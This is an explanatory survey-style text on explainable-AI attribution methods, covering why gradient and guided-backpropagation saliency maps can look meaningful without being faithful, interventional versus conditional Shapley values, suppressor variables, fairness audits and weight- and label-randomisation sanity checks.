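A class's logit is the sum of two terms. The first represents the classifier's decision, and the second, which is the same for every class, represents how typical the image is overall. Shifting every logit by the same amount changes only the second term and leaves the softmax output unchanged. A logit's gradient includes both terms, so a map can resemble the data because of a term that plays no part in the classification.

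This derivation doesn't show that the hidden density is a good model of real images. Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether a better match produces better maps by training an 18-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. They trained one ordinary version and three with an extra term in the loss:

- *Score matching* improves the match by pulling the logit's gradient towards the gradient of the data's log-density. Nobody knows that density, but an equivalent objective needs only the training images. It rewards logits that curve downwards around those images and have small gradients there.
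- *Anti-score-matching* worsens the match by rewarding upward curvature, up to a limit.
- *Gradient-norm regularisation* only penalises large gradients.

The hidden density models were checked by starting from random inputs and following each network's gradient to generate images of a given class, then testing whether a separate classifier could recognise them.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
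|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Score matching and gradient-norm regularisation gave maps that looked more like the objects, and anti-score-matching gave the noisiest maps. The clearer maps were also better at identifying pixels the network did not need, as measured by its accuracy after the experimenters replaced those pixels with the image's average colour.

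Srinivas and Fleuret also used gradients from each of the four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. The score-matched network's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels were dispensable to the ordinary network. This suggests that much of the information in a clear map is about the data, which both networks learned from. Alternatively, a smoother network's gradients may better predict the effect of large changes to the image.

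The results support a link between density and maps, but they don't isolate density as the cause. Gradient-norm regularisation produced the most recognisable images although it was not designed to model the data, so smoothness could explain both the images and the maps. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its density model is poor in at least one respect and is unlikely to be the whole reason ordinary maps look meaningful. Score matching reduced accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at the main setting, though other settings gave better accuracy.

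The density reading also applies to pixel perturbation, a test that removes pixels and records the change in the logit. If v is the change to the image, then

fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) = log [p(x + v | i) / p(x | i)]

The test therefore measures how much less typical of its class the image becomes when it is altered. In the two-input example with the shift, setting x2 to 0 at (1, 3) lowers the first logit from 301 to 1 without changing either probability. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead. They also advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers at all. That seems too strong, because the gradient still contains the decision term, and subtracting one class's gradient from another's removes the shared term.

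### Backward rules that copy the image

Some methods produce clear maps because of the way they modify the backward pass. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image when the network is untrained. Their network has one layer of convolutional filters, a ReLU and an output layer, and all its weights are random numbers centred on zero. The argument runs as follows:

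1. A filter slides over the image and multiplies its weights by each small patch. It switches on where the sum of these products is positive.
2. The filters that switch on for a patch therefore tend to resemble it. Their other differences are random, so with enough filters their average points in the same direction as the patch.
3. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it adds up the active filters using only positive output weights. The sum resembles the patch.
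4. Combining the results for all patches approximately rebuilds the image.

The plain gradient also keeps the negative output weights, so positive and negative contributions cancel on average, and the map of an untrained network is random noise. The choice of class barely affects guided backpropagation, because any class's output weights would give nearly the same average.

Convolution makes an image easier to recover because each small patch contains few values. Nie and colleagues recovered a clearer image from a convolutional network with 64 filters than from a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

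In a trained network, the reconstruction is only partial. Many early filters respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more of the image. This makes the background look clean, as if the method had found the relevant object. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the trained classifier VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

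Several versions of LRP lose information about the class in a different way. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) analysed rules that pass back only positive contributions. Under these rules, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. In a small example, every layer has two units. The first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% and 60%.

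| Layers passed | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.57, 0.43) |

After five layers, it hardly matters where the relevance started, which in a classifier is the class the user wants to explain. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix that turns every starting vector into the same pattern, differing only in scale. The attribution map still depends on the image and the early layers, but the last layers, which determine the class, lose their influence.

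One test measured how much information from the later layers is lost when relevance is sent back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and sent both back. For most of the modified backpropagation rules, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. One LRP rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture.

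DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues disabled this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem because it is close to gradient times input on ReLU networks. Negative scores can make a map look cluttered, but removing them during the backward pass can also remove information that distinguishes the classes.

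Some attribution maps highlight the object in a photograph whatever class they are meant to explain. According to Sixt and colleagues, this fault was easy to overlook because standard image collections usually show one object per photograph, so such maps look correct on nearly every image. Randomising the later layers' weights exposes the fault, because the maps barely change.

### Multiplying by the input, and the edges of a convolution

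Gradient times input can show the outline of an object even when the gradient is meaningless. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, multiplied an image by random numbers instead of the gradient and found that the structure of the image dominated the product. The effect is strongest for images that are mostly black, such as handwritten digits, because black pixels always score zero.

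Integrated gradients with a black baseline shares this property, so the shape of a digit in either kind of map is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise the digit. The signs of the scores and their relative sizes within the bright strokes are more informative.

The plain gradient can pick out edges even though it isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. In this network, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active ReLUs.

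A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the filter computes 3 times a pixel minus 2 times its right-hand neighbour, and the row continues at the same brightness on both sides.

| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter result before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | −7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In regions of even brightness, all the units are on, and each pixel has a gradient of 3 − 2 = 1. At the jump in brightness, one unit switches off, so the two pixels beside it each lose one of their two connections. These pixels stand out in the map even though the filter is untrained. The gradient is correct, since this network does respond differently to them, but the edge in the map comes from the image and the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

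### Why adversarial training gives cleaner maps

Changing how a network is trained can also make its attribution maps less noisy. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image slightly, usually by no more than a small amount ε per pixel, to cause as large an error as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. The resulting networks tend to have sparse gradient maps, with most scores near zero and the rest concentrated on the object.

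A linear model shows where the sparsity comes from. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the most damaging change lowers the score by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ are the weights. Training against these changes penalises the sum of the absolute weights, as the LASSO does, which pushes many weights to zero. If ε instead limits the overall length of the change, √(Σ(change in pixel i)²), the penalty is ε × √(Σwᵢ²). Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two identical pixels leaves the first penalty unchanged but cuts the second by about 29%, so the second favours spreading the weight out.

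Lunk, Garreau and colleagues extended this explanation to ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026). Their theorem assumes that the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow while ε and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of complexity. The theorem applies only to two-class problems and a close variant of adversarial training.

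Experiments by Lunk and colleagues suggest that the effect extends to deep networks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNets had smaller and sparser gradients than ordinary ones. With a small ε, the gradients became sparser while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary networks. Training against changes of limited overall length did not increase sparsity on the measure they used for this comparison. A map's sparsity therefore partly reflects the kind of attack the engineers trained against.

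Sparsity alone doesn't explain why the remaining scores fall on the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) divide an image into a *signal*, which carries information about the label, and a *distractor*, which is independent of it. If photographs of cats and dogs have backgrounds unrelated to the animal, the background is the distractor. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier's probabilities lie entirely in the signal, because changing the background doesn't change the probability of "cat".

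This differs from the density account, in which the background also affects how typical an image is. If Srinivas and colleagues are right, a map can resemble the object because the network relies on the object, and a clear map would then also be accurate. Their evidence for networks trained to be robust is experimental. These networks were less sensitive to changes that make an image less realistic, and their gradients looked more like those of image generators. The division into signal and distractor may fail when there are many varied classes, since the background then often helps to identify the class.

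### Whether cleaner maps are more faithful

Adversarial training produces a different network rather than making the gradient a more exact description of the original, so a map of the new network doesn't explain the original one. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

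A cleaner gradient may still reveal more about its network's decisions. The direction that changes a decision fastest is perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. A linear classifier's gradient always points in this direction. But a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the nearest boundary may lie in a different piece from the image, so its gradient may point in another direction. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, prove that the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the boundary if it changes slowly between the image and the boundary, as it tends to do in robust networks.

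Researchers compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at the nearest altered version they could find that changed the predicted class. On ImageNet, the distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. This drop fits the theory, though some of it may come from smaller gradients rather than better alignment.

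Results from tests that remove pixels are more mixed. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Higher ROAD values mean the map was better at finding pixels the network needed.

| Images | Gradient: ordinary → adversarial | Integrated gradients: ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
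| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

Three of the six scores rose, and the other three barely changed. Even the gains are hard to attribute to the maps, because two networks may react differently to missing pixels regardless of which map is used to choose the pixels.

The maps' stability also depends on how one measures it. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, the maps of adversarially trained models changed less than those of standard models, but they changed more relative to the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the outputs steadier, so the second result may partly reflect smaller changes in the logits. Smoothing the activations in an early layer reduced this relative instability.

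In the same paper, 65 graduate students rated how much gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images made them trust the classification. The average rating rose from 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, whose maps were cleaner. The maps' ROAD score, a measure of faithfulness, changed much less, from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10.

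The benefit may also be specific to images, where people can recognise the patterns that robust networks rely on. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that in other kinds of data these patterns may not make sense to people, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful.

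## Correlated features and the choice between model and data

Correlations in the data can also affect an attribution, even when the method copies nothing from the input. They matter most for the Shapley value, which depends on the rule for filling in absent features.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's age and years of work experience, and the applicant is 22. Computing the Shapley values requires the model's output when only age is present. The *interventional* rule fills in experience with values from random people in the data, whatever their age, and averages the model's outputs. The *conditional* rule does the same but uses only 22-year-olds.

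Let S be the set of features that count as present, x_S their values in the input, and X a random example from the data. E stands for the average. The two rules are:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the absent features X_rest follow their overall distribution
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The rest of the Shapley calculation is the same under both rules, and the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. Sarpong and Commey note that the rules agree only when the features are independent. Some papers call the interventional rule "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold".

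An example with perfectly correlated features shows how they differ. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1, both have a mean of zero, and the model is f = x1, which ignores x2.

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | x1 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |
| **Scores for (x1, x2)** | **(x1, 0)** | **(x1/2, x1/2)** |

Under the interventional rule, adding x2 never changes the output, so x2 gets no credit. Under the conditional rule, x2 reveals x1. Whichever feature is added first brings the output up to x1, and adding the other changes nothing, so the two share the credit equally.

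Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but computed it with the interventional one, which is much easier, and justified this by assuming independent features. Other researchers then disagreed about whether the definition or the computation needed correcting.

### Causes of the output or realistic inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the computation was right all along. They distinguish an applicant's real work experience from the number that the bank enters into the model. In the real world, age and experience affect each other. Inside the computer, the numbers entered are simply causes of the output, and someone can change one of them without changing the rest. The absent features should therefore keep their overall distribution:

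E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here Y is the model's output, and "do" means setting the inputs rather than observing them. The right-hand side is the interventional rule, which requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. Janzing and colleagues object to the conditional rule because, in cases like the copied feature, a feature can get a nonzero score even if the model doesn't depend on it.

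The interventional rule can create impossible inputs, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that a model has not been trained on such inputs and may behave erratically on them. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

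Frye and colleagues tested this on outlier detection. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features got the five highest scores. Interventional explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

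The errors arose because mixing features from two normal points often produces an outlier. The detector is right to flag these mixtures, so the interventional scores may still describe its behaviour accurately, but they poorly explain what is unusual about the point being explained.

Other experiments show how well a program computes its target, but not which target to choose, because each side measured error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the interventional score. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley value as the truth. In one simulation with ten features, the average error was 1.18 for ordinary KernelSHAP and 0.20 for the best of their own methods.

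The difference can be large in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' account balances and transactions, which they sorted into 12 groups of correlated features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional rule and lowered it the most under the interventional rule.

### True to the model or true to the data

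*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right rule depends on the goal. Someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves should use the interventional rule, but the conditional rule may be preferable for learning about the process behind the data. The paper gives an example of each.

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, using records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features once by interventional Shapley values and once by conditional ones. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional method assigns credit to features that the model hardly uses.

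This result was close to guaranteed, because the log-odds of a logistic regression are linear, and in a linear model the interventional score is the amount by which the output falls when the feature moves to its average. The test therefore shows that the interventional rule measures the effect of changing one feature in the model while the others stay fixed. It doesn't show that an applicant could follow the advice, since someone who works longer hours to raise their income may change other features at the same time.

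The second example is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a LASSO, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional rule spread credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking.

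However, the biologist could also change the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the LASSO with an elastic net, which tends to keep correlated features together, interventional scores recovered the genes about as well as conditional scores had for the LASSO. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the main calculation for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. Chen and colleagues think that most uses of explainable AI call for explanations that are true to the model.

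How little a conditional score may depend on the model becomes clear when the model is very good. Suppose that f gives the true probability of the label for every input. If we average this probability over the absent features, given the ones present, we get

v(S) = p(y | x_S)

This is the probability of the label given the features in S, and it no longer contains f. Frye and colleagues derived the formula and checked it on a survey of drug use. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed a second set of Shapley values from their accuracies. These values agreed with the average conditional scores of the original forest.

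Frye and colleagues consider this a strength, and it is one for a researcher who wants to know which features predict LSD use. But it also means that an accurate model's conditional scores mainly describe the data. Another equally accurate model would get much the same scores, even if it relied on different features.

The conditional rule gives the same scores to any two models that agree on the data, even if they differ elsewhere, which is a stronger property than implementation invariance. Suppose that x1 is smaller than x2 in every record. The models min(x1, x2) and x1 then agree on every record, so their conditional scores are identical. The interventional rule can give them different scores if the two features' ranges overlap, because it will sometimes combine an x1 from one record with a smaller x2 from another. The difference matters to an engineer who expects such inputs after deployment.

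Calling the conditional rule "true to the data" also overstates what it can show about causes. *FADO* (2026) argues that both rules explain the fitted model, not the process that generated the data, and that Shapley methods for explaining that process need a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. The interventional rule concerns only interventions on the model's inputs. It can estimate what the bank's model would output if someone entered ten more years of experience, but not how working ten more years would affect the applicant.

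The conditional rule is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires knowing how the absent features are distributed given the values of the present ones, and there may be no other record with exactly those values. Aas and colleagues work around this by giving more weight to similar records. As the user broadens what counts as similar, the result approaches the interventional rule.

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared six classes of estimator. They recommend fitting a standard distribution if the user knows roughly what form the data take. Otherwise they suggest a generative model, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. The scores then depend on a second fitted model as well as the one being explained, and a strange score could come from either. The extra effort may not help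 the reader, since conditional scores made analysts more confident but no more accurate in the audit reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026).

Researchers still use both rules. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops its statistical theory only for the interventional rule. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for conditional importance, arguing that this is the relevant quantity for identifying which features carry information about the prediction. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) largely agrees with Chen and colleagues that whether correlation's effect on a feature's importance counts as a distortion depends on what the measure is for.

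### Features that only cancel noise

Both rules can give credit to a feature that carries no information about the label by itself. Suppose that one sensor measures a signal z plus a disturbance d, and another measures only the disturbance:

x1 = z + d and x2 = d

Let z and d be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and equal variance. The label is z, and the two features are x1 = z + d and x2 = d. The model x1 − x2 recovers the label perfectly. Knowing x2 alone does not help predict z, but subtracting it removes the noise from x1. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a *suppressor*.

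At z = 1 and d = 3, the sensors read 4 and 3, and the model outputs 1.

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 4 | 2 |
| x2 | −3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores for (x1, x2)** | **(4, −3)** | **(1.5, −0.5)** |

Because the model is linear, the interventional rule amounts to replacing an absent sensor's reading with its average, 0. The conditional rule instead uses the best guess of z given the sensors that are present. If only x1 is present and it reads 4, the guess is 2, because on average half of the reading is signal. If only x2 is present, the guess stays at 0. Adding x2 after x1 lowers the guess from 2 to 1. The score for x2 is the average of its two effects, 0 and −1, which is −0.5.

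Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, regard any such credit as a fault. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label:

Xⱼ is important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

The requirement that important features be associated with the label does not make every associated feature important. The scores derived for a similar two-class problem show that the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and both kinds of Shapley value all violate this requirement by giving importance to a suppressor, which has no association with the label. Ignoring low scores would not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found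 in experiments that SHAP, LIME and LRP failed to reject suppressors.

Wilming and colleagues worry that people who see a feature scored as important will probably assume it is related to the label. A pathologist, for example, might look for familiar patterns in the highlighted parts of a tissue image and take them as confirmation of a false belief.

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed one remedy for linear models, scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example, the covariance is the variance of z for x1 and zero for x2, because d and z are independent. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-sensor example and, as its title suggests, treats credit for suppressors as a false positive in more complex models too.

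The model does use x2, however. If x2 rises by 1 while x1 stays the same, the output falls by 1. If the second sensor breaks and always reads 0, the model outputs z + d, and half the variance of its output is noise. An engineer who relied on the covariance score would see no reason to maintain that sensor. Even critics of attribution such as Clark and colleagues agree that an optimal model has to use suppressors, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* notes that x2 depends on the label once x1 is known.

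The score of −3 is therefore correct as a statement about the model, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the disturbance is related to the label. Wilming and colleagues have good reason to expect people to make this mistake. That is a reason to explain what the score means, or to report the association with the label separately, but it doesn't show that the method has misdescribed the model.

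The association requirement also rules out features that matter only in combination. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent fair coin flips and the label is whether they differ. Neither flip is associated with the label, but together they determine it, and no model could do better than chance without both. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their example is the product of two independent coin flips, which shows this if the flips are coded as −1 and 1, but not if they are coded as 0 and 1, as they are in the paper.

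Martin and Haufe instead look for a remedy in causal knowledge. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose in their example is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, but it changes what a glucose reading means. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is over 99% if C is 20 and below 0.1% if C is 100, because a large breakfast is enough to explain the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates lowering the chance of diabetes, as if a big breakfast protected against it.

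Their method, cc-Shapley, changes what it means for other features to be present. To score a feature Xⱼ, it uses

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

in place of the usual difference. When scoring breakfast, it treats glucose as if someone had set it by hand. Glucose then no longer depends on either breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no clue about diabetes and gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its positive score.

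This removes the misleading result, but the user has to supply the causal graph, which generally can't be inferred from the data alone. The scores also describe the patients rather than the model, because Y in these formulas is the true label, not the model's output. A good diagnostic model should lower its estimated probability of diabetes when the input shows that the patient ate a large breakfast, and a doctor checking for this needs breakfast to have a nonzero score.

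### Auditing a model for discrimination

The choice of rule matters for fairness audits because other features can stand in for a protected attribute such as sex. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but its average interventional score for sex was zero. An auditor who looked only at that score might conclude that the sex bias was gone, even though the two networks had similar conditional scores.

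A conditional score can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index, yet the conditional rule gave it credit because it is correlated with features in the model. They suggest that an auditor could use this to check a sensitive attribute that a company has excluded, though they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find stand-ins for it. Credit alone doesn't prove discrimination, because a feature can receive it just by being correlated with legitimate ones.

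*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an audit in which a second classifier, the inspector, predicts each person's group from all the Shapley values of the model's decision about them. If the predictions are better than chance, the auditor concludes that the model treats the groups differently, even if their average outcomes are the same.

In one comparison of two racial groups on a US census employment task, the inspector's AUC was 0.744. This is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. An inspector given only the model's predictions reached 0.524, so the attribution scores showed group differences that were barely detectable in the predictions. But an inspector can also succeed because the model uses a relevant feature, such as education, whose distribution differs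 between groups, and someone still has to judge whether that is acceptable.

With interventional scores, this audit can detect a proxy for sex that the score for sex alone would not reveal. If a model ignores the sex column but uses an exact copy of it, the score for sex is zero, but the person's sex can be inferred from the copy's score.

With conditional scores, the same audit can raise a false alarm. Suppose the model is f = x1 and x1 has the same distribution in both groups. A second column, x2, equals x1 plus 1 in one group and x1 minus 1 in the other. The model ignores x2, so the interventional scores are (x1, 0) and contain no information about the group. The conditional rule gives x2 some credit because x2 is correlated with x1. An inspector could use the two conditional scores to work out x1 and x2, and therefore the group, although the model's output depends on neither the group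 nor anything related to it.

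## Experiments that scramble the weights or the labels

Conditional Shapley values can be the same for two equally accurate models that rely on different features. In their 2018 study of saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues tested for a more extreme version of this problem. They kept the image fixed, destroyed what the network had learned, and checked whether the attribution map changed.

### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

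The *model parameter randomisation test* replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The architecture stays the same, but the network can no longer classify anything. If an attribution method produces nearly the same map for both networks, the map can't help an engineer find a fault that the trained network learned, because the randomised network doesn't have that fault.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two versions. In the cascading version, they started with the layer that produces the logits and randomised one more layer at each step, until no trained weights were left. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in the others, to find out which layers a map depends on.

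The *data randomisation test* scrambles the labels instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than chance. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map for a scan looked the same whether the network was trained on the real diagnoses or the random ones, the map could not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

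The networks were Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Only the small networks went through the label test. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the signed scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated
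- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch
- the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps

As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs against random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value indicates that two maps have something in common.

### Which maps changed

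The results differed sharply between methods.

| Method | Random weights | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs become unrelated | Digit stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

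Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also barely changed when the weights became random. In the layer-by-layer version, guided backpropagation's maps also stayed almost the same whichever layer was random.

Grad-CAM passes in the table, but that result depends partly on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two guided methods.

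In the most worrying example, Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and drew a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the weights with random ones and drew the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist who found the first map convincing would have found the second just as convincing, even though random weights contain no information about bones.

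Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network and no training data. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector's output, and they also changed least in the tests. Edges often fall on parts of the photograph that seem relevant to the class, which helps explain why such maps convince people. Guided backpropagation's backward rule partly rebuilds the image, but this comparison doesn't show that the method computes only edges.

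### What the sign hides or reveals

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. In the maps for the photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

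Both methods multiply by the input, which can produce such a split. Suppose an image has two black pixels and four white ones, and the gradient at each white pixel is either 1 or −1. Gradient times input then gives the following scores.

| | Black | Black | White | White | White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Random network | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
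| Absolute value, either network | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The signed scores have a correlation of 0, and the absolute values have a correlation of 1. Maps of the absolute values in shades of grey are therefore the same for both networks, and they look like the image itself. Maps with positive scores in red and negative ones in blue differ visibly.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, showed that the method passes the cascading test if one compares signed scores. They were replying to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a companion paper to the saliency study. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites their reply. Comparing signed scores is fairer to the method, since the sign is part of the score. But many users see only a picture of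 absolute values, and the failure still applies to what they see.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the similarity comes from the multiplication. The researchers computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between input and baseline. Without it, the SSIM between original and randomised maps was about half as high, and from the third randomised layer on, the maps looked like noise. The researchers recommend viewing maps both ways.

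### Whether the task decides the verdict

An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to the digit too, since the image contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps for the two networks are not evidence for or against the method. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs often show a single centred object.

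Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first group of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

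Guided backpropagation passed the test every time. For the paired photographs, its map highlighted only the espresso with the trained network and both pictures with a random one. The plain gradient also passed, so the results on these tasks give no reason to prefer either method.
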